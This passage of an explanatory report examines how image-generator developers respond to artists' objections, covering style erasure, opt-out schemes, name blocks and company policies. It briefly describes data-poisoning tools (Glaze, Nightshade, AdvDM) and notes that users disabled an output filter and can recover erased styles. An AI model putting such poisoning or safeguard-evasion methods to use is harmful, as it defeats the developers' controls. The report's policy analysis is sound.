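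Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation for the side effects. They copied one of 16 edited layers at a time into the original model. The most important layer accounted for an average of 72% of the effect when the edit erased a celebrity's face, but only 21% when it erased an artist's style. A style involves line, colour and texture throughout a picture, so removing it means changing more of the model. The figure for ordinary objects was only slightly higher, at 26%, so this can't be the whole explanation.

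Their alternative weakens the style while the model generates a picture, without changing the model's weights. It preserved the requested objects slightly better than the other methods, but ESD and MACE did better on some measures of style removal. The main test covered only seven styles, with 15 pictures for each.

People can sometimes recover blocked or erased styles, so a developer shouldn't promise an artist that either method is permanent.

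### Alterations artists make to their own pictures

Artists can also act themselves by making small changes to a picture before posting it. The picture looks almost the same to people but misleads a model trained on it. Glaze makes the model learn a different style from the one in the picture. Nightshade, a related tool, disrupts the connection a model learns between words and pictures.

*Adversarial Example Does Good* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called AdvDM. It adds noise to the artist's picture, measures how badly a diffusion model predicts that noise, and adjusts the picture slightly to make the prediction worse. It repeats this many times and limits the total change so that the picture still looks normal. When someone tries to extract the artist's style from the altered picture, the model should get a poor description of that style.

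These tools are most useful for new work, particularly against someone who wants to make an adapter from a few recent pictures. They can't protect unaltered copies that are already online or remove a style from a model that has already learned it. Moayeri and colleagues add that the alterations usually take a lot of computing and reduce image quality, which may deter artists whose portfolios have to look good. AdvDM also calculates its changes using a particular model, so the artist can't be sure they will work on the next model.

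### Models that people have already downloaded

Some developers release their models' weights for anyone to download. They can later withdraw the files or publish a version edited to remove an illustrator's style, but they can't delete the copies on other people's computers. Those copies would still work even if a court ordered the developers to destroy their own.

Name blocks and output filters offer little protection once a model is released, because they are separate from the weights. The first version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter for explicit images, which users could easily disable. A developer that intends to release a model should therefore delete works before training and finish any erasure before release. A developer that runs the model only on its own servers can add a name block or replace the weights for every user at once.

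### Checking the illustrator's five requests

A search of the training collection can show the illustrator that her files have gone, and tests of the model's outputs can show whether it still imitates her. If she has requested both changes, she needs both checks, because neither result proves the other.

The most direct way to measure her pictures' influence would be to train a second model without them and compare the two. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison as its reference for judging how much a group of pictures contributed to an output. For Stable Diffusion, even this study retrained an existing model for each style instead of training one from scratch. Its faster method estimates the result by making a model unlearn the group. This was about 100 times faster on a small image dataset, but the paper describes it as an approximation, not certified deletion.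 Giving an auditor access to the developer's training records would usually be more practical.

A test of style should also allow for some resemblance to the illustrator's work, which is normal even in pictures by other people. In Gandikota and colleagues' study, real pictures by similar artists averaged 3.16 out of 5 for similarity, almost as high as the AI imitations. The developer should compare sets of outputs with the illustrator's pictures and with pictures by similar artists. If people who know her work find the outputs no closer to hers than the other artists' pictures are, the developer has done about as much as she can reasonably expect.

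| Her request | What the developer can do | Test that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all 400 pictures | Remove the files and any copies it can find from the training collection, apart from restricted evidence, and train the next model without them | An auditor searches the collection for her web addresses and matching pictures, then checks the records to confirm that the new model used this collection |
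| Block her name | Refuse or rewrite requests that contain any known form of her name | Testers submit many requests with each form, and the logs show that none reached the model with her name in it |
| Stop the model drawing in her manner | Erase the style linked to her name, knowing that this may not remove the manner itself | Reviewers compare outputs from before and after with her work and similar artists' work, and check that other styles and general quality have survived |
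| Delete the user's adapter | Remove it if the file is on the developer's site, and block identical uploads | The link and site search no longer find the file, and the site rejects the same file when a tester uploads it |
| Withdraw outputs A, B and C | Delete A and filter near copies; keep B out of the gallery; take C down or remove the signature, and filter for her signature | The three files no longer appear in public as they did, repeated requests with A's original caption return no near copies, and a large sample of new outputs doesn't contain her signature |

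## How companies have handled objections while the law is unsettled

Developers could test and document each of the removals the Lyon illustrator wants, but no large company appears to offer artists anything that thorough. Most have agreed to one or two of these removals and ignored the rest. Some leave works out of future training, some refuse users' requests to imitate an artist's style, and a few have bought licences.

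### Opt-outs at Stability AI and OpenAI

In December 2022 Stability AI agreed not to train Stable Diffusion 3 on works whose owners objected through Spawning, a new organisation that builds tools for artists. According to VentureBeat's *Stability AI to honor artist opt-out requests for Stable Diffusion 3*, artists could register their objections on Spawning's website, Have I Been Trained. The site also let them search the data used to train existing image models. The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data* reports that artists had until 3 March 2023 to object.

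Spawning counted about 80 million opted-out works, but individual artists registered very few of them. Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023) reports that just over 40,000 came through the website, while more than 79 million came from platforms such as ArtStation, where professional artists post portfolios, and large rightholders such as the picture agency Shutterstock. All were in LAION's dataset of 5.85 billion pictures and made up about 1.4% of it.

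The agreement applied only to the next model, so artists' names still worked as prompts in earlier versions of Stable Diffusion. A Stability help page, *Why are my generated images defaulting to cartoon style?*, says that a request for an image in an artist's style may produce a cartoon. But the page describes this as a safeguard against realistic pictures of public figures, so the safeguard gives artists no real protection.

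When OpenAI announced DALL·E 3 in September 2023, it introduced a form that let owners exclude their pictures from the training of future models, according to PetaPixel's *DALL-E 3 Announced, Photographers Can Opt Out of its Image Training Data* (2023). Artists called the process "enraging" because it was so slow and detailed, DIYPhotography's *OpenAI lets artists opt out of AI training data* reported. Bloomberg Law's *Dall-E 3 Is Stoking an Artist Revolt Against AI Scraping* pointed out that the form might not stop imitation of their styles.

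In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it planned to release a tool called Media Manager by 2025. The tool would let creators identify their works and say whether OpenAI could train on them, according to *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works* (Goldman, 2024). OpenAI missed that date, and a former employee told TechCrunch "I don't think it was a priority", in a report quoted in *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (mjtsai, 2025). The tool still hadn't launched when The Decoder wrote about OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 in autumn 2025, and there is no sign that it has launched since.

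The robots.txt entry that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed to honour in October 2026 does part of what Media Manager was supposed to do, but it works website by website instead of recognising a work wherever it appears. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, lists publicly available information from the internet among the model's training sources. It describes filters for personal information and explicit material, but doesn't mention artists' opt-outs.

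### OpenAI's rule on living artists and the Studio Ghibli pictures

OpenAI has been more willing to restrict what users can request. In June 2023 its deputy general counsel, Che Chang, told a conference that the company would soon stop users from generating pictures in the style of living artists, "even though it's not legally necessary". *OpenAI To Bar Users From Copying Living Artists, Atty Says* (Eslinger, 2023) also reports that OpenAI hoped to keep the option of training on those artists' work. The rule therefore gave artists less control over their pictures than an opt-out from training would, but they didn't have to apply to be covered.

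When DeviantArt launched its generator DreamUp, artists had to fill in a form to get their names, aliases and named creations added to a list of blocked phrases, according to *Creatives Fight Back*. The form did not protect artists who had never heard of DreamUp.

OpenAI kept its rule when it added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) says that the model could imitate some artists when a prompt named them, and that this had raised concerns among creative people. OpenAI called the refusal a "conservative approach" while it learned how creative people used the tool. The card gives no figure for how often the refusal works.

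The card shows why a company might want to refuse as little as possible. In one set of tests covering all its content rules, OpenAI compared its filters alone with the filters plus ChatGPT's refusals. Adding the refusals raised the rate at which the system avoided forbidden pictures from 95.5% to 97.1%, but lowered the rate at which it allowed acceptable requests from 94.1% to 85.6%.

Within days of the launch, social media filled with family photos and memes redrawn to look like Studio Ghibli films. eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined in by changing his profile picture. ChatGPT refused some of these requests on copyright grounds and fulfilled others. OpenAI then explained that it still blocked the styles of individual living artists but said "we do permit broader studio styles", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI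 blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles*. OpenAI also praised the pictures as original fan creations.

Studios may deserve less protection than individual artists, but the distinction works badly for Studio Ghibli. Its co-founder Hayao Miyazaki, who directed many of its best-known films, is alive. A user who couldn't ask for Miyazaki's style could get something very close to it by naming his studio.

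It is unclear whether the living-artist rule still applies in late 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published in April, doesn't mention artists' styles, and neither does the September card. OpenAI may have kept the refusal without describing it again, but an artist who wants to rely on the rule has to use a document about a model the company has since replaced.

### Sora 2 and the change to opt-in

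OpenAI released Sora 2 and an app for sharing its videos on 30 September 2025. Users could put copyrighted characters in their videos, and one user added Ronald McDonald to an episode of the dating show *Love Is Blind*. Copyright owners reportedly had to opt out to keep their works from appearing, according to *OpenAI’s “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (Barkin, 2025). eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2* adds that they couldn't opt out everything they owned with one request, although OpenAI accepted complaints through a copyright form. Disney opted out, and users then reported that they couldn't generate Spider-Man or Darth Vader.

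The policy lasted about a week. Altman then promised an opt-in system that would give rightholders more detailed control over characters, according to Gizmodo's *You Can't Use Copyrighted Characters in OpenAI's Sora Anymore*. Later in October, OpenAI promised artists, performers and other individuals the right to decide whether and how Sora could simulate them. MPR News (2025) reports that the actor Bryan Cranston had alerted the union SAG-AFTRA to possible abuses. The union's director, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said that rightholders couldn't feasibly find every use of their material.

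Disney later agreed to license characters such as Mickey Mouse for Sora and to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI. But in March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora and that the two companies were winding down their partnership, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). The app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the end date for software developers' access. The opt-in policy governed the app for less than seven months. The policy covered characters and likenesses in videos, and OpenAI did not promise to retrain Sora without anyone's work.

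### Midjourney, Adobe, Civitai and the music companies

Midjourney has offered artists much less. Its founder, David Holz, told Forbes in 2022 that the company had not sought living artists' consent, and that artists could not yet have their names blocked in prompts. He said Midjourney was looking into opt-outs but would need a way to check that the person asking was the artist. Midjourney accepts copyright complaints, but it doesn't appear to have introduced a general opt-out from training or a ban on living artists' names. Since 2024 it has let users upload a picture and ask for others that look like it, so a user can imitate an artist without typing a name.

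Adobe trained the first model of Firefly, the image generator it launched in 2023, on pictures from its own stock library, openly licensed works and works whose copyright had expired. It pays a bonus to stock contributors whose pictures it uses for training. But Adobe relied on its existing contracts for permission, and some contributors complained that they had never knowingly agreed to let it train a generator on their pictures. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that about 5% of the training pictures were AI-generated, including some from Midjourney. An artist's work could therefore have influenced Firefly indirectly even if the artist had never sold a picture through Adobe.

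Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters*, updated in September 2026, prohibits people who sell AI pictures through its stock library from using artists' names or phrases such as "in the style of" in their prompts, titles or keywords. The rule is stricter than OpenAI's because it applies whether or not the artist is alive. However, it governs what contributors can submit, and Adobe may be unable to see the prompts they used.

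Civitai, which hosts adapters, has let artists report models that use their art. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, it banned content that depicts real people. The ban covered only likenesses, so an adapter that imitates an illustrator's drawings could stay.

Recent music deals do the most to replace existing models. Universal Music settled its lawsuit against the music generator Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music settled with Suno a month later. Suno said it would introduce licensed models in 2026 and retire its existing ones. Under Warner's deal, artists and songwriters can choose whether to make their names, voices and compositions available to Suno's users for new music. Labels negotiated these choices for their artists, but freelance illustrators usually have no label to negotiate for them.

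| Policy | What it restricts | Who can ask | Existing models | What the artist can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability AI's opt-outs | Works in the next model's training data | Artists, platforms and large rightholders | Unchanged | Whether Spawning registered the objection |
| OpenAI's removal form | Works in future training data | Owners of the works | Unchanged | Very little |
| OpenAI's living-artist rule | Requests for a style | Nobody has to ask | Same weights, with refusals added | Whether a test prompt fails |
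| Sora 2 after the change | Characters and likenesses in videos | Rightholders and people depicted had to opt in | Same model, with restrictions added | Test prompts, until Sora closed |
| Midjourney's complaints process | Material reported as infringing | Copyright owners | Unchanged | Whether the reported item disappears |
| Adobe Firefly | Unlicensed works in training data | Nobody has to ask, but stock contributors have no separate opt-out | Unchanged | Adobe's general description of its sources |
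| Civitai's reports | Adapters | Artists whose work was used | Downloaded copies survive | Whether the page disappears |
| Warner's deal with Suno | Names, voices and compositions in new music | Warner's artists and songwriters opt in | Suno promised to retire them | Whether the old models disappear |

None of these companies appears to send individual artists evidence that it trained a model without their work. Artists can test a refusal by typing their names into a prompt, but they have to rely on the company's statements about what was in its training data.

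### Why companies chose these policies

The companies' own explanations are the best evidence of their motives, though they are also public relations. Stability AI (2023) told Congress that its training was fair use, but that it acknowledged "the depth of feeling" among creators and would honour their opt-outs. Chang said that OpenAI wanted to help people create and did not want to replace artists. Both companies were responding to artists' anger or wanted to appear to be.

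OpenAI has also given a reason for having fewer restrictions. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, its head of model behaviour wrote in March 2025 that AI company employees should not decide what people may create. The post describes a move from blanket refusals to preventing real-world harm. It doesn't discuss artists' styles, but this preference for users' freedom would explain why OpenAI allowed the Ghibli pictures. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* also points to political pressure on US AI companies to make their content rules "less woke".

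The claim that companies acted out of fear of lawsuits is mostly an inference, though often a good one. Sora 2 and the Ghibli pictures both caused public anger, but OpenAI changed its policy on characters within a week and defended its policy on studio styles. Copyright protects characters such as Spider-Man but not a general look, so the legal risk was much greater with Sora. Hollywood's unions and talent agencies also complained about Sora, so it is unclear how much OpenAI was responding to the law and how much to their influence. The evidence is stronger for the music companies Suno and Udio, which made their agreements to settle lawsuits.

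Litigation explains the earlier policies less well. Stability accepted Spawning's opt-outs in December 2022, a month before Sarah Andersen and the other artists sued, so it may have expected a lawsuit but wasn't reacting to theirs. OpenAI's own lawyer thought the company could lawfully imitate living artists' styles, so concern about copyright liability alone gave it little reason to refuse requests for them.

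A company might also avoid safeguards because a court could read them as an admission of wrongdoing. Stability and OpenAI both offered artists something while carefully denying that they had to, which fits this theory. But no public document shows that either company held back a safeguard for this reason. American evidence rules generally prevent plaintiffs from using a later precaution to prove earlier wrongdoing, although they may use it to show that the precaution was feasible if the company disputes this. A developer that blocks one illustrator's name would find it hard to argue that it can't block another's.

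Safeguards can help in court too. Getty dropped its London claim about Stability's outputs after Stability blocked the prompts behind them, and the U.S. Copyright Office thought that output filters could support a fair use defence. A company therefore has legal reasons to add output filters even if it worries about how doing so will look.

The Supreme Court's decision in Cox, which made it harder to hold companies liable for ignoring notices, came too late to explain most of these policies. OpenAI announced Sora's closure the day before the ruling. Three large companies agreed on a shared opt-out seven months after it, which is some evidence that Cox did not make companies stop caring about objections. The ruling may still make companies slower to answer individual complaints, but that would be hard to see from outside.

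European law seems a more likely reason for that shared opt-out, though this is an inference from timing. The companies announced the opt-out less than three months after the European Commission gained the power to fine AI providers, and a common signal makes it easier to respect rights reservations. European law can't explain refusals to imitate an artist's style, because EU copyright law doesn't require them.

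Licensing revenue helps explain why characters and famous singers receive better treatment than illustrators. Disney and Warner own large catalogues that an AI company may want to offer its users, and an opt-in system lets them sell permission to use those catalogues. However, Bloomberg reports that the Disney deal was entirely in stock warrants (rights to buy shares) rather than a cash licensing fee. No one has shown that OpenAI closed Sora because of copyright. Bloomberg reports that the company wanted to simplify its products, while Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) cites the large amount of computing power Sora used.

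### Whether opt-outs are a workable compromise

An opt-out lets a developer keep training on most of the internet while leaving out the work of people who object. Asking the owner of every picture first would be impractical, because many owners are unknown and most would never reply. An opt-out also respects artists who don't mind, or who like the idea of contributing to a model. Stability has shown that a company can process tens of millions of objections if somebody collects them in a usable form.

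Platforms can make it much easier for artists to object. The software company KitBash bought ArtStation in August 2026 and soon announced that protection against AI training would become the default. Plunkett (2026), in *ArtStation Has New Owners*, estimates that 90–95% of the portfolios he linked to in more than a decade of writing about video game art were on the site. Changing its default setting could therefore register more artists' objections than years of individual forms, if AI companies respect it.

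The case against opt-outs is that they make artists do the work. An artist has to learn that a company exists, find its form, list her pictures and repeat this for the next company. OpenAI at first rejected blanket opt-out requests for Sora 2, and Crabtree-Ireland's point about finding every use applies even more strongly to an illustrator with no staff. Protection can also come too late. Plunkett describes artists' reactions to ArtStation's new default as somewhere between "finally" and "fine, but it's too late", because AI companies could already have been scraping the site for years.

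The take-up figures are ambiguous evidence of how strongly artists object. Only about one in 2,000 of the works opted out through Spawning came from people using its website. A developer could say that few artists objected strongly enough to act, while artists could answer that few had heard of Spawning or had time to search a huge dataset. The 79 million bulk opt-outs are also hard to interpret, because Shutterstock was already licensing pictures to OpenAI and so had a commercial reason to keep them out of a free dataset, whatever its photographers thought.

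Companies continue to choose opt-outs for new products. In July 2026 Meta released a tool that let people make AI pictures of any adult with a public Instagram account unless that person had opted out. The tool didn't notify people when someone used their likeness, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). People are unlikely to object to a use they don't know about, so a low opt-out rate in such cases is very weak evidence of consent.

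BNN Bloomberg's *Artists are quitting Instagram and Facebook over fears AI will steal* (2026) describes artists who have stopped posting on Meta's platforms or moved to sites such as Patreon, partly because of proposed changes to Meta's terms. Neither is an obvious solution, since an illustrator who hides her work from AI companies also hides it from clients. The report also mentions Matty Burnham, a British watercolour artist who found fake profiles selling AI versions of his paintings. A training opt-out wouldn't have removed those profiles.

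Opt-outs seem workable for excluding files from future training, especially when a platform objects on artists' behalf, but they are a poor way to prevent imitation. OpenAI's refusal to imitate living artists' styles is closer to what the ethical case supports, because it protects artists who have never contacted the company.

### How two of these policies would answer the illustrator

If the developer followed Stability's 2023 policy, the illustrator could search for her pictures, and the developer would leave any she registered out of its next model. It would keep offering the current model, and her name would still work as a prompt. The policy wouldn't affect the adapter or the three outputs.

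She would do better on her second request if the developer followed OpenAI's policy from March 2025. The developer's system should then refuse prompts that ask for her style by name, even if she had never written to the developer. But the refusal depends on the system recognising her as a living artist. If the image generator had learned her name from captions but the software that checks prompts did not recognise it, the generator might still imitate her style. She should therefore send the developer every form of her name and test each one.

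She could use OpenAI's removal form to ask that all 400 pictures be kept out of future training, though the application is tedious. She could report output A as a copy. Output B would remain, as would any picture made by a user who described her style without naming her. She would need to file a separate complaint about the false signature on output C. To object to the adapter, she would still have to write to the site that hosts it.
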